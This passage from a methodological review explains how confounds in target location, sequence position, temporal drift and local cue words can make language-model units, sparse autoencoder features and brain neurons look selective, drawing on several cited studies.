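In the original study, the network solved every puzzle, so the squares of the winning line were also the squares of the line it chose. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, separated the two by repeating the tests on 8,648 puzzles in which an intermediate layer favours the winning move but the network finally plays another. The third-move square of the winning line still had an unusually large effect, though somewhat smaller than in solved puzzles. A probe predicted the third move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% for solved puzzles. The effect therefore doesn't depend on the network playing the winning line. But 87.3% of these puzzles involve a sacrifice, so the mix of puzzles is as unbalanced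 as before.

### The target token in language models

A language model's target is the token it has to predict, and the target's "place" is that token's entry in the vocabulary. Two collections of text can differ in which tokens the model has to predict, just as two sets of mazes can differ in where the cheese is.

Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Target-Token Asymmetry Can Masquerade as Depth Specialization*, showed how this can make early layers look specialised for mathematics. They disturbed either the first or the last third of a model's layers by mixing 20% of an average activation into each layer's output. They then measured the drop in accuracy, D, on solutions to school mathematics problems and on Wikipedia articles, and computed

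[D(early, maths) − D(early, Wikipedia)] − [D(late, maths) − D(late, Wikipedia)].

A positive score suggests that the early layers matter more for mathematics. When the researchers scored predictions three tokens past the visible text, the score was positive in all five models. They broke it down by type of target token in three of them:

| | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.2-3B | Gemma-2-2B |
|---|---|---|---|
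| Whitespace among targets (maths, Wikipedia) | 8.1%, 2.5% | 9.5%, 2.8% | 8.2%, 2.7% |
| Score, all targets | +0.025 | +0.043 | +0.042 |
| Score, whitespace only | +0.518 | +0.822 | +0.716 |
| Score, whitespace excluded | −0.025 | −0.033 | −0.013 |
| Score, both weighted by Wikipedia's mix | −0.012 | −0.012 | +0.007 |

The mathematics solutions contain many spaces that count as separate tokens, for example before a number. Disturbing the late layers made the models predict a space at 70% to 91% of positions in these solutions, whatever the correct token was. Accuracy on the spaces rose from about 2% to between 79% and 95%. The formula subtracts this rise as negative damage, which increases the score. The early layers therefore appeared important for mathematics because disturbing the late layers made the models predict spaces.

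The different mixes of tokens explain only part of the positive score. In the Qwen model, a score of about +0.021 remains when both texts are given the mathematics solutions' mix of targets. Whitespace has a large positive score, so the sign of the total depends on how much weight whitespace gets. In the Gemma model, the total stays positive even with Wikipedia's mix. Matching the mix is therefore not enough here. The breakdown by token type is more informative because it shows that the effect is confined to predicting whitespace, which is not mathematical reasoning.

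Repeating the experiment on more models would not have exposed the problem, since the mix of tokens stays much the same. Li and colleagues found they could anticipate it by comparing the tokens in two collections before running any model. Without whitespace, all 14 positive scores turned negative among the pairs they rated as high or medium risk, compared with 2 of 10 among the other pairs.

A related problem affected ordinary next-token prediction, which is a more usual test than predicting three tokens ahead. With a different disturbance, content words had small positive scores, from about +0.009 to +0.015 in five models. The undisturbed models correctly predicted more of the content words in the mathematics solutions than in the other text, so they had more correct predictions to lose. When the researchers matched the two texts on the share of words that the undisturbed model predicted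 correctly, the scores fell to between −0.003 and +0.003, and every confidence interval included zero.

### Tabulating and moving the target

Before running a model, a researcher can tabulate how many targets lie in each region, how far away they are and in which direction the first step leads, separately for each condition. For text, the researcher can count target tokens by type. If the conditions differ on these measures, any unit that separates them may be encoding the target's location.

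The next step is to change the target's location and record the unit again. Adding an upside-down copy of every maze balances the upper and lower halves, and would turn the 80% and 30% of the earlier example into 50% in both conditions. Mirroring and rotating do not balance everything, though. If the goals are near the edges in one condition and near the centre in the other, any reflection or rotation will leave them that way.

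The most useful change to the maze depends on the rival explanation. Reflecting a maze across the diagonal from the lower left to the upper right swaps "up" and "right" but keeps the cheese in the upper right region, where the network saw it in training. Reflection is therefore a good way to test whether a supposed signal of nearness is really a signal to go up. It can't separate the effect of the cheese from that of the corner, because the cheese stays near the corner. To do that, the researcher has to move the cheese away. This usually changes the length of the route as well, so it is best to try several new places, including some at the original distance.

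Moving the target can also produce inputs unlike those in training. If a unit stops following the cheese when the cheese is in the lower left, it may have been following the corner, or the network may process such mazes poorly. Networks trained with the cheese in other regions can help distinguish these explanations. If their direction channels point to the regions where the cheese was during their training, the training location is the more likely cause.

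Once castling is no longer possible, a chess position can be mirrored left to right, which moves the target to the other side of the board while preserving every piece's distances and attackers. Comparing the two positions shows whether an effect depends on a particular part of the board, but it does not replace a comparison with a matched square within the same position. Flipping the board top to bottom doesn't work, because pawns move in only one direction.

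In a multiple-choice test, the researcher can move the correct answer from A to C and leave the wording alone. In running text, the researcher can sometimes change the target by changing the format, for instance by removing the separate space before a number. Where that isn't possible, Li and colleagues recommend storing each target token and whether the model predicted it correctly, so that the researcher can break down the result by token type without rerunning the model.

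## When the conditions differ in sequence position or length

Two sets of texts can have the same targets but differ in how far into each text the researcher measures the unit's activation. Worked solutions, for example, are longer than short answers. Similarly, an animal is less thirsty when it makes its last choices of the day. Many units change with sequence position alone, so either difference can be mistaken for selectivity.

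### How position gets into activations

Attention, the operation that moves information between tokens in a transformer, does not depend on word order, except that in most language models each token can draw only on itself and earlier tokens. Designers therefore add a position signal. GPT-2 and other older models add a learned vector for each position to the token's own vector before the first layer, so the activation of a unit whose input weights overlap with these position vectors will change with position, whatever the text is. Many newer models, including Llama and Qwen, instead rotate the vectors that attention compares, by an angle that grows with position. This adds no position vector to the activations, but they can still depend on position. For example, an attention head that weights all tokens so far equally gives the first token a weight of 1/120 at token 120 and 1/180 at token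 180, and later layers can use the difference.

In *Neurons in Large Language Models* (2023), Voita, Ferrando and Nalmpantis described "positional" neurons, which switch on and off largely or entirely according to position. They studied OPT models with 125 million to 66 billion parameters and recorded only whether each neuron was active. In the smaller models, groups of these neurons marked out ranges of positions, while the larger models encoded position less explicitly. OPT uses learned position embeddings, so the same neurons may not exist in models that use rotary position embeddings.

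The first token's activations are often far larger than those of later tokens. These "massive activations" occupy a few dimensions, and later tokens attend heavily to the tokens that have them. In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, Delisle and Tan (2026) found that a single direction accounted for 70% to 99.9% of the variance in the middle layers of ten language models. Leaving out the first position cut that share from 97% to 3% in Llama-3.1-8B, but it stayed at 99.7% in Qwen-2.5-7B. Researchers who discard the first token should therefore check that doing so lowers this share in their model.

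SAE features have the same problem. The autoencoders that Delisle and Tan trained split the dominant direction among 38 to 106 features, and in the Llama models these features were active almost only at the first position. The split also varied between training runs. In the five worst-affected models, 43 to 48 of the 50 features that mattered most to the model's predictions had no counterpart in another run, compared with 19 to 27 of 50 features picked at random. When Delisle and Tan removed the dominant direction before training and added it back to the output, 73% to 99.5% of the top 50 features recurred across runs in the affected models. They did not test whether features were selective for a condition, but a researcher who searches such an autoencoder for selective features could easily pick one that only marks the first token.

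Position also matters because the context grows. At token 180, the context contains more evidence about the topic than at token 120, the next word may be easier to predict, and in a transcript of a chess game, fewer pieces remain on the board. A unit should therefore count as a detector of conclusions only if it responds to an early conclusion and not to late text that contains no conclusion.

Measuring at a different position in the sequence can even reverse an effect. In *When More Becomes Less* (Wang, 2026), the prompt repeats a word up to 30 times. Immediately after the repetitions, the model's probability of producing the word again rises with the number of copies and levels off. One clause later, the probability rises and then falls with the number of copies. At that later position, Qwen2.5-14B's probability dropped from 0.22 with 3 copies to 0.07 with 30. These are output probabilities,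 not unit activations, but a researcher who measures units at only one of the two positions could be just as misled about the effect of repetition.

### Last tokens, averages and maxima

Suppose a unit's activation rises by 0.01 per token and does not respond to the condition itself. If a researcher measures it at token 180 on average in condition A and token 120 in condition B, the mean activations differ by 60 × 0.01 = 0.6, entirely because of the difference in position. If the positions have a standard deviation of 40 tokens within each condition, the activations have a standard deviation of 0.4, and Cohen's d is 0.6 / 0.4 = 1.5. Adding noise with a standard deviation of 0.3 to the activations lowers d only to 1.2.

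Researchers rarely choose different positions on purpose. They often read the last token of a prompt because it is the only one that can draw on the whole prompt, and its position equals the prompt's length. If prompts average 180 tokens in one condition and 120 in the other, the difference in length is therefore enough to produce the gap of 0.6. An extra 20-token instruction in the template for condition A would raise this unit's activation by 0.2.

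Averaging over all the tokens changes the size of the error without removing it. The average position in a prompt of L tokens is (L + 1)/2, so the gap halves to 0.3, but the spread due to length also halves. If the noise is independent from token to token, averaging removes most of it too, so d rises from 1.2 to about 1.5 and the unit looks more selective than it did at the last token.

Averaging over tokens reverses the direction of the error for a unit that is active only at the first token. If its activation is 60 there and 0 everywhere else, its average is 0.33 in a 180-token prompt and 0.5 in a 120-token prompt, so it seems to respond more strongly to the shorter prompt. Measuring only at the last token would show no difference, because the activation there is 0 in both prompts.

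Using the maximum also causes problems. The rising unit usually peaks near the end of the prompt, which brings the gap back to roughly 0.6. A large first-token activation can also hide a real response. If a unit outputs 60 at the first token and 5 whenever the condition holds, its maximum is 60 in every prompt. Cutting every text to the same length, as Ma and colleagues did, does not remove the effect of the first token.

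Reading every prompt at token 100 would remove the rising unit's gap, but token 100 is 83% of the way through a 120-token prompt and 56% of the way through a 180-token one. A unit that responds to signs that a text is about to end could therefore differ between the conditions. Distance from the start and distance from the end are separate nuisance variables, and a single reading position can't equalise both when prompts differ in length.

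The whole distribution of positions has to match across conditions, for instance bin by bin in a histogram, because matching only the average length can leave a confound. If all the prompts in A have 150 tokens, while half of those in B have 100 and half have 200, the averages are equal, but a neuron that is active only between tokens 125 and 175 would still separate the two conditions perfectly at the last token. Subtracting a linear trend in position would not remove this effect, because the neuron responds to a range of positions.

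### Two position controls for chain-of-thought states

If the researcher has already recorded the activations, control labels can show how much a probe could gain from position. Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026) used two such controls in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, a study of chains of thought, the steps a language model writes out before it answers. For each token of a chain, they took the model's activations at one layer, called its state, and patched them into the last position of a prompt that asked for the answer alone. They labelled the state "recovering" if the model then answered correctly and "failed" if it did not.

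Linear probes, trained separately for each of 25 tasks and two models, could predict this label from the state. On questions that the probes had not seen, the mean AUC was 0.84 for LLaMA 3.1 8B and 0.80 for Qwen 2.5 7B. But recovering states are more common early in the chain, so a probe could beat chance by detecting early tokens.

How much position could help a probe depends on how steeply the success rate falls along the chain. Suppose 30% of the states in the first half of the chains recover the answer and 10% of those in the second half do. Then 75% of the states that recover it are from the first half, compared with about 44% of those that fail. A probe that detected only which half a state came from would have an AUC of 0.5 + (0.75 − 0.44)/2, or about 0.66.

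The first control, which Mehrafarin and Konstas call the origin control, gives all states at a position the same random label. For example, every state at token 37 might be labeled "recovering" and every state at token 38 "failed". These labels are unrelated to the answers, so a probe can predict them only by detecting each state's position in the chain. The within-position control shuffles the real labels among the states at each position. This preserves each position's true success rate but breaks the link between a state and its outcome, so a probe trained on these labels can use only the success rates.

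| | Real labels | One random label per position | Labels shuffled within position |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA, mean of 25 tasks | 0.836 | 0.615 | 0.552 |
| Qwen, mean of 25 tasks | 0.796 | 0.599 | 0.532 |
| LLaMA, Multistep Arithmetic | 0.879 | 0.747 | 0.699 |
| Qwen, Causal Judgement | 0.524 | 0.545 | 0.482 |

The scores for random labels show that the states carry information about position. The scores for shuffled labels show that, on average, this information helps little in predicting which states recover the answer. Together, they make it very unlikely that differences in success rate between positions explain the probes' results. In LLaMA's arithmetic task, however, position alone gives an AUC of 0.70, so anyone who reports the 0.88 should report that figure too. In Qwen's Causal Judgement task, the probe does worse on the real labels than on the random ones, and there is no good evidence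 that it detects anything.

The within-position control is more relevant to a claim of selectivity because it uses the success rates on which the confound would depend. A low score on the origin control would be less reassuring, because neighbouring tokens probably have similar states. A linear probe may therefore fail to learn labels that jump from one token to the next, even if it can easily tell early tokens from late ones.

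Both controls define position by counting from the start of the chain. Token 100 may be the last step of a short chain and the middle of a long one, and shuffling mixes the two. A probe on the real labels could therefore still score better by detecting that a chain is nearly finished. It could also score better by detecting easy questions, if their states recover the answer more often at every position. A researcher could test for both by comparing recovering and failed states from the same question at similar distances from both ends of the chain.

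### Slow drift and the action-value neurons

In brain recordings, sequence position is usually the trial number within a session. A neuron's firing rate can drift over an hour because the animal gets tired or less thirsty, or for no known reason. The drift may differ in direction from session to session, but within one session it can correlate with anything else that changes slowly, and researchers often record a given neuron in only one session.

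This possibility led to a dispute about action values. An action value is an animal's estimate of the reward it can expect from an action, such as pressing the left lever. In the usual model, each choice of the action moves the estimate towards the reward just received:

Q(t + 1) = Q(t) + α[R(t) − Q(t)],

where R(t) is 1 for a reward and 0 for none, and α is the learning rate. Researchers fit the model to an animal's choices, reconstruct Q for each action on every trial, and look for neurons whose spike counts follow it. Studies of the striatum, a structure deep in the brain that is involved in learning from reward, had reported that 12% to 40% of neurons did so.

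Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein (2018), in *Striatal action-value neurons reconsidered*, ran the standard test on simulated neurons that could not have encoded action values. They simulated learners choosing between two actions over about 170 trials, divided into four blocks with different reward probabilities. Separately, they simulated neurons whose firing rates started at 2.5 spikes per second and followed a random walk, with a standard deviation of 0.1 for the change on each trial. They paired each neuron with a random learner and counted it as an action-value neuron if its spikes were significantly related to exactly one of the two action values.

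Just under 10% of the neurons that did not encode an action value should have passed the test by chance, but 42% did. Of the simulated neurons that did encode one, 42% also passed, so the test could not distinguish the two kinds. Results were similar when the researchers paired real recordings with action values from unrelated simulations. The pass rate was 36% for neurons from a monkey's motor cortex, 23% for those from the auditory cortex of anaesthetised rats, and 43% for those from rats' basal ganglia, which include the striatum.

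The test fails because it treats the trials as independent. If the firing rate and the action value both change slowly, neighbouring trials repeat almost the same information. Suppose each trial's firing rate has a correlation of r with the previous trial's, the action value has one of s, and both correlations fade geometrically over longer gaps. The variance of the measured correlation between the two series then grows by a factor of about

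(1 + rs) / (1 − rs).

When r and s, the trial-to-trial correlations of the two series, are both 0.9, the factor is about 9.5, and 170 trials carry as much information as 18 independent ones. The usual threshold of 2 standard errors is then about 0.65 true standard errors from zero, and roughly half of all unrelated pairs exceed it. If either correlation is zero, the factor is 1 and the test works.

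Longer sessions don't lower the false-positive rate. The factor stays the same as trials accumulate, and with random walks the false-positive rate increases. Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein doubled the number of blocks and found no improvement.

Shuffling the trials to test a correlation still assumes that they are independent. A researcher who shuffles the spike counts and recomputes the correlation many times gets the null distribution for a neuron with no drift. In the example with 170 trials, the shuffled correlations have a standard deviation of about 0.08, whereas correlations between unrelated drifting series have a standard deviation of about 0.24. A measured correlation of 0.2 is 2.6 standard deviations from zero by the first figure and less than one by the second. Shuffling only within blocks preserves each block's average but still destroys the drift inside it, and Elber-Dorozko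 and Loewenstein found that this version also accepted too many neurons. A procedure that first removed neurons whose activity differed between identical blocks had the same problem, accepting 18% of random-walk neurons when it should have accepted 2%.

A valid null must preserve the drift in both series while breaking the link between them. Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein compared each neuron's relation to the action values of its own session with its relation to those of other sessions. This method misclassified random-walk neurons only at the chance rate of about 10%, but it detected 29% of the true action-value neurons instead of 42%. In the rat basal ganglia recordings, the standard analysis had classified 32% of neurons as encoding action values at a stricter threshold. The session comparison reduced this to 3.6%, when about 2% would pass by chance.

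Harris (2020), in *Nonsense correlations in neuroscience*, compared several methods on simulated drifting signals and got the best results from "pseudosessions". In this method, the researcher uses the experiment's random procedure to generate sequences of blocks that the animal never experienced, then checks whether the neuron's activity tracks the real sequence more closely than the generated ones. This works only for variables that the experimenter randomised (The Transmitter, *Nonsense correlations and how to avoid them*). For an animal's spontaneous behaviour, comparing sessions is an alternative.

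The most direct reply came from a group whose earlier studies were among those criticised. In *Robust and distributed neural representation of action values*, Shin, Jang and colleagues (2021) reanalysed their recordings from 27 rats with four tests that preserve drift. One compared sessions, one generated pseudosessions, and two kept the strength of a neuron's fluctuations at each time scale but randomised their timing. The share of action-value neurons was smaller than with the standard test. With pseudosessions and randomised timing, it remained above chance in every region except the dorsolateral striatum. With the session comparison, it remained above chance in fewer regions, including parts of the striatum and the hippocampus.

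Shin and colleagues argue that the session comparison is too strict for their experiments. The better side switched at every block and the blocks were all about 40 trials long, so the action values in one session resembled those in another, or their mirror image. A neuron that follows the values in its own session will therefore also correlate with those of other sessions, which makes its correlation with its own session hard to distinguish from the rest. The objection is reasonable, and it also applies to pseudosessions, which use the same block structure.

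Shin and colleagues also defended a method from their earlier work, which adds the spike counts of the previous three trials to the regression. It did not produce excess false positives on their simulated neurons, though Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein had found that a similar correction failed. The disagreement may come from how quickly the simulated firing rates drift. In Shin and colleagues' simulations, the correlation in the underlying firing rate is 0.8 from one trial to the next and falls to about 0.01 after 20 trials, so the previous three trials capture most of it. The random walks that Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein simulated drift over the whole session. Slower drift is a harder test because learning also takes tens of trials.

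The reanalysis makes it unlikely that drift explains all the action-value signals in these recordings, and confirms that the standard test overestimated how common they are. It is less certain what the remaining neurons encode. In a separate simulation without drift, Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein found that 38% of neurons that encoded only the probability of choosing an action were misclassified as action-value neurons, because that probability depends on both values. Shin and colleagues found that most of their action-value neurons also varied with the sum of the two values, their difference, or both.

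Randomising the order of trials avoids the problem of drift. Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein simulated a task in which a coloured cue on each trial indicates one of four pairs of reward probabilities, in random order. They related the spike counts in the last 200 of 400 trials to those probabilities. The test detected 59% of the true action-value neurons and wrongly accepted 8.5% of the random-walk neurons, slightly below the rate expected by chance. The false positives returned when they used estimated action values instead, because those estimates change gradually as the animal learns, even when the cues are in random order.

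A language model's activations at neighbouring tokens are also correlated, even though its weights are fixed. Mehrafarin and Konstas had 1.77 million states from LLaMA at each layer, but these came from only 9,120 questions, and they kept all the states from a question together when they split the data for training and testing. Significance tests need similar care. If a label changes slowly along a text, such as "this passage is part of a proof", a researcher can't treat every token as a separate observation or shuffle the labels token by token. Pairing the activations from one text with the labels from another of the same length preserves the slow changes in both, as the session comparison does for neurons.

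## When the conditions differ in local structure

Two sets of inputs can match in target location and sequence position but differ in what immediately surrounds the place where the researcher reads the unit. High-level conditions such as "the agent is unsure" or "this text is reasoning" usually come with particular walls, words or layouts nearby. A unit that detects only these surroundings can separate the two sets just as well as a unit that tracks the condition. For example, a unit that seems to recognise safety tests may respond only to the layout of multiple-choice questions.

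Suppose a researcher looks for a unit that signals uncertainty in a maze agent by comparing squares where the agent's two best moves are about equally likely with squares where one move is almost certain. Junctions, which have at least three open neighbours, make up 90% of the uncertain squares and 15% of the certain ones. The rest are corridor squares, which have two. A unit that outputs 1 at junctions and 0 in corridors averages 0.90 on the uncertain squares and 0.15 on the certain ones, even though it outputs the same value for certain and uncertain squares of the same kind. A convolutional network can easily learn such a unit, since a 3 by 3 filter can count the openings around its central square.

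To test whether a unit responds to hard choices or to openings in the wall, the researcher can open a wall beside a corridor square to create a short dead end. This makes the square a junction without making the agent's choice harder. If the agent's move probabilities barely change but the unit's activation jumps from 0 to 1, the unit is responding to the opening.

Written-out reasoning differs from web text in local structure because it uses words such as "wait" and "let's" more often. Suppose a feature outputs 5 on "wait" and 0 on every other token, and each text is scored by its highest activation, as Ma and colleagues did. If "wait" occurs in 30% of the reasoning texts and 2% of the web texts, Cohen's d is about 0.83 and the AUC is 0.64. That d is typical of the top 100 features in their study, so a feature that detects only one fairly common word would score about as well as they do.

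### One neuron with three apparent meanings

Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) gave an early warning in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*. They ran 624,712 sentences from four corpora through the language model BERT and read the ten that most activated a given neuron in the last layer. In questions from the website Quora, the top sentences for neuron 221 were about the meaning of songs. In a set of Wikipedia passages, they began with a date and described historical events. In novels, they described people taking things out of a pocket, a coat or a briefcase.

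Two annotators looked for a common pattern in each set of ten sentences. Both found one in 80% of the sets from neurons, but also in 82% of the sets from random directions, which have no particular reason to represent anything. They both found one in only 14% of the sets of randomly drawn sentences. Neurons showed an average of 2.5 distinct patterns across the four corpora.

Bolukbasi and colleagues suggest three causes. The corpora occupy different regions of BERT's activation space, so the sentences furthest along a direction come from a different neighbourhood in each corpus. Sentences in the same neighbourhood tend to be alike, so they share a pattern even if the direction has no meaning of its own. Annotators also sometimes see patterns that aren't there.

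Some directions seem to have a stable meaning. Within a single corpus, a word's frequency rose or fell steadily with a neuron's activation for 23% to 30% of the word-neuron pairs, compared with 1.7% expected by chance, but only 1.9% of the pairs showed a steady change in all four corpora. A researcher with one corpus can't tell which pairs would hold up in the others, so Bolukbasi and colleagues advise testing on several datasets.

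Testing on more datasets helps only if the surrounding text differs between them. If "wait" is common in every corpus of written-out reasoning, a feature that detects "wait" will pass a test for reasoning features in all of them. The researcher then has to alter the texts.

### Inserting cue words into web text

Ma and colleagues did this for the features they had selected by contrasting reasoning text with web text. They studied 22 configurations across six models, varying the model, layer, reasoning corpus or ranking score. One corpus contained solutions to hard mathematics problems and the other answers to questions from many fields, both with the reasoning written out.

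For each feature, they listed the tokens with the highest average activation in the reasoning corpus, along with the top two- and three-token sequences. They inserted a few of these into 64-token web texts in eight ways, such as putting three tokens at the start, scattering them through the text or replacing random words with them. They then compared 500 altered texts with 500 unaltered ones and classified the feature by the largest Cohen's d from any of the eight methods.

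The table gives the number of features in each class, out of the top 100, for three configurations with the mathematics corpus.

| Class | Largest effect of insertion | Gemma-3-12B, layer 22 | Gemma-3-4B, layer 22 | Gemma-2-2B, layer 13 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token-driven | d of 0.8 or more, p < 0.01 | 23 | 63 | 2 |
| Partially token-driven | d from 0.5 to 0.8, p < 0.01 | 6 | 9 | 18 |
| Weakly token-driven | d from 0.2 to 0.5, p < 0.05 | 16 | 18 | 36 |
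| Context-dependent | d below 0.2, or p of 0.05 or more | 55 | 10 | 44 |

In Gemma-3-12B, 45 of the 100 features responded at least weakly to the inserted tokens. Insertion raised the mean activation from 416.5 to 549.8, close to the 558.3 that the same features reached on real reasoning texts. But these means are far above the medians, so the largest activations account for much of them. The median rose from 26.2 to 68.5, only about a third of the way to the 144.2 on reasoning texts.

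In the 14 main configurations, between 45% and 90% of the features responded at least weakly to a few inserted tokens. The paper's abstract gives this range for all 22 configurations, but its appendices include values from 43%, in the Gemma-2 models, to 96%, when features were ranked by how much more often they were active on reasoning texts. These figures include small effects. Features with a large effect made up 23% to 66% in the main configurations and only 1% to 8% in the Gemma-2 models. Dependence on inserted tokens is therefore common, but its strength varies greatly between models.

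Few of these features are likely to respond to one word alone. *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?* (Cho, Wu and colleagues, 2026) searched for features in which one word accounts for at least 60% of the top 20 activating tokens and the highest activation clearly exceeds the second. It found 364 such features among 294,912 in GPT-2 Small, 91% of them in the first layer. The figures vary with the model and the type of autoencoder, but they suggest that deleting "wait" from a corpus would not remove the confound. Each feature needs to be tested with its own list of tokens.

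### Counterexamples for the remaining features

A context-dependent feature may still respond to a style or a sentence pattern that three inserted tokens can't reproduce. Ma and colleagues therefore took up to 20 of these features per configuration and used another language model, Gemini 3 Pro, to guess what each one detects and then write texts to test the guess.

Gemini wrote two kinds of text to test the feature. The first kind contained the suspected pattern but no reasoning. Such a text counted as a false positive if it activated the feature above half of its maximum on reasoning texts. The second kind paraphrased the reasoning passages that activated the feature most. A paraphrase counted as a false negative if the activation stayed below 5% of that maximum. Gemini wrote five texts of each kind per round and stopped after ten rounds, or once it had three valid counterexamples of each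 kind.

One feature in Gemma-3-4B was highly active on passages such as a plan for working out how many stickers Jane has left. Gemini generated the hypothesis that the feature detects "I" combined with words such as "first", "effectively" and "thoroughly". The feature was active on a text about stocking a break room with coffee when the text contained these words, but not on a plain account of Jane's sticker problem, seven minus four.

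Gemini classified none of the 248 features from the main configurations as genuine reasoning features, with high confidence in 236 cases. The 126 analyses from the other eight configurations had the same outcome.

### Why a sparse dictionary may favour cues

Ma and colleagues also give a theoretical reason to expect cue features. Training penalises a sparse autoencoder for its total activation, so a pattern that always looks the same costs less to represent than one that takes many forms. Their model describes the activations on a reasoning text as

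h = a v₁ + b g.

Here v₁ is the direction of a cue such as "wait" and a is its strength. The random vector g represents everything that varies between ways of expressing the same reasoning, and b scales it. g has a variance of 1/(k − 1) in each of k − 1 other directions, so its squared length averages 1 for any k.

The model assumes an ideal dictionary W, which contains exactly these k directions, all at right angles. The feature activations z are the values that minimise

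‖h − Wz‖² + λ Σ|zᵢ|,

where λ is the strength of the penalty. Because the directions are at right angles, each activation can be worked out separately. The solution takes h's component along each direction, shrinks it by λ/2, and sets it to zero if it was smaller than that. The cue keeps an activation of a − λ/2, provided that a is larger than λ/2. The other components have a typical size of only b/√(k − 1), so most of them fall below the cut-off when k is large. Ma and colleagues prove that the expected sum of their squared activations is at most

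b² × 2φ(u)/u, where u = λ√(k − 1) / (2b)

and φ(u) = e^(−u²/2)/√(2π) is the height of the standard bell curve at u.

For example, let a and b both be 1 and λ be 0.5, so the cut-off is 0.25 and the cue keeps an activation of 0.75. If the rest of the reasoning varies over four directions, each component has a typical size of 0.5, and about 42% of the squared size survives, by the exact formula in the proof. If it varies over 100 directions, the typical size falls to 0.1. The upper bound on the surviving share is then 1.4%, and the exact figure is about 0.24%.

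A similar result holds for autoencoders that keep only a fixed number of the largest activations. If they keep 10 and the variation covers 10,000 directions, the expected share that survives is at most 2.2%.

The conclusion depends on the assumption that reasoning varies evenly over many directions. If a model had one stable direction for backtracking, the penalty would preserve it as it preserves the cue. The proof also starts from a finished dictionary and does not describe how training would produce it. Ma and colleagues call the theory motivational, which seems right because it explains how cue features could arise but does not establish that reasoning is spread out this way. The problem can also arise without sparsity, since Bolukbasi and colleagues found misleading patterns in ordinary neurons and random directions.

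### How far the results go

The original contrast compares mathematics solutions with web pages, which differ in subject and style as well as in reasoning. A feature for formal explanation or mathematical notation would therefore rank high. It could also easily count as context-dependent, because inserting three tokens does not turn a web page into mathematics. The selection also depends heavily on the corpus. For the same layer of the same Gemma-3 model, only 11 to 32 of the top 100 features for mathematics were also in the top 100 for general questions. The study is therefore strong evidence against this way of finding reasoning features. Comparing worked solutions with bare answers to the same questions might produce better candidates.

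Noise alone can't explain the results, even though taking the largest of eight effects could inflate them. With 500 texts in each group and no real effect, the standard error of d is about 0.06. A single method would then give a d above 0.2 for fewer than 1 in 1,000 features, and at least one of the eight would do so for fewer than 1%.

A more serious weakness is that none of the eight methods inserts random tokens. Ma and colleagues compared the altered texts only with unaltered ones, so disrupting the text may have caused part of the increase in activation. In Gemma-3-12B at layer 22, putting the tokens at the start had the largest effect for 69.7% of features. Activations at the start of a text are often unusual, and inserting any three words there may raise the activation of some features. If a feature's own tokens raise its activation by 0.6 standard deviations and random tokens raise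 it by 0.4, only 0.2 of the increase is specific to its own tokens. The top tokens of other features would make an even better control, since they come from the same reasoning corpus.

Even with that control, a response to an inserted "wait" would show only that the word is enough to activate the feature. The feature could still track backtracking. "Wait" may be part of how a model begins to backtrack, so inserting it could activate the feature by making the model briefly process the text as if a correction were coming. To find out whether the word is necessary, the researcher has to remove it and keep the reasoning.

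The paraphrases were meant to do this, but the study relied on Gemini to judge what counted as reasoning and whether a paraphrase kept the meaning. The measured activations determined only whether a text passed the thresholds. Ma and colleagues published the counterexamples for one configuration, and some are debatable. One supposedly non-reasoning text describes a captive who needs to hide before the guards return and then reach a ventilation shaft, which most people would call planning. Another passage starts to work through the ethical risks of AI step by step, but its paraphrase only states a conclusion about biased data. A feature that tracks planning in general, or working through steps, could fail on both texts.

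The definition of a genuine feature is also strict, since a feature that is right on nearly all ordinary texts still fails if Gemini finds a few exceptions. But the exceptions were not hard to find. Three quarters of the features needed at most two rounds, so at least three in ten of Gemini's attempts of each kind usually succeeded. (The paper gives these figures for 153 features, although its main results add up to 248.) Gemini's success rate makes it unlikely that the features track reasoning reliably, but it doesn't show how often they fail on ordinary texts.

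Ma and colleagues limit their conclusion to single features selected by a contrast. They do not rule out features that respond to both a cue and some aspect of reasoning. Information about reasoning could also be spread across many features, in which case no test of individual features would find it.

### Paraphrases with baselines and passages without cues

Two later studies fill some of these gaps. Lin, Sondhi and Qi (2026), in *Measuring Semantic Abstractness of SAE Features via Nonlocality*, repeated the insertion test on DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B and added two baselines to the paraphrase test. They recorded each feature on the original text, on a paraphrase of similar length, on the original tokens in shuffled order and on an unrelated text. The share of the activation that the paraphrase retains is

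R = (paraphrase − unrelated) / (original − unrelated),

and the share for the shuffled text follows in the same way. Their score is the median share for paraphrases minus the median share for shuffled texts.

If a feature's activation is 10 on the original, 6 on the paraphrase, 7 on the shuffled tokens and 1 on the unrelated text, then the paraphrase retains 56% of the activation above the unrelated-text baseline and the shuffled text retains 67%. The negative difference between paraphrase and shuffled text indicates that the feature depends more on which words are present than on what they say together, though 56% alone might look like fair evidence that it follows the meaning. The median score was higher in the context-dependent class than in the token-driven class, so the two tests broadly agree.

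Lin and colleagues also measured how much of the preceding text a feature's activation depends on. They calculated how sensitive the activation is to a small change in each of the last 128 tokens, turned the squared sensitivities into shares p(t) that add up to 1, and took the entropy −Σ p(t) log₂ p(t). The entropy is 0 if only one token matters and 7 if all 128 matter equally. In a random pair of one token-driven and one context-dependent feature, the context-dependent feature had the higher entropy 73% to 84% of the time, depending on the layer.

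This supports the classification without relying on a language model's judgement, but the classes overlap considerably. At layer 19, the average entropy was 4.38 for token-driven features and 4.68 for context-dependent ones, equivalent to depending equally on about 21 and 26 tokens respectively. Even features that respond to inserted words therefore depend on a good deal of context. High entropy also doesn't show that a feature tracks reasoning, because a feature for formal style would depend on many tokens too.

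Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Token Scale*, tested whether the problem comes from training autoencoders on single tokens. They trained some autoencoders on single-token activations and others on activations averaged over passages of 32 to 512 tokens, all from the same layer of Qwen3.5-9B-Base. They then looked for features specific to each of five kinds of reasoning, including planning and backtracking. Each feature had to respond more to its own kind of reasoning than to either the other four or general text, which removes some of the differences in subject and style.

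The test passages separate cue words such as "wait" from the reasoning. In some, a plan changes without any cue word. In others, a cue word appears but nobody revises anything, as when a visitor is asked to wait by an entrance. A feature from one type of autoencoder trained on averages detected 66% of the backtracking passages without cue words, while the best features from the two token-level autoencoders detected under 5%.

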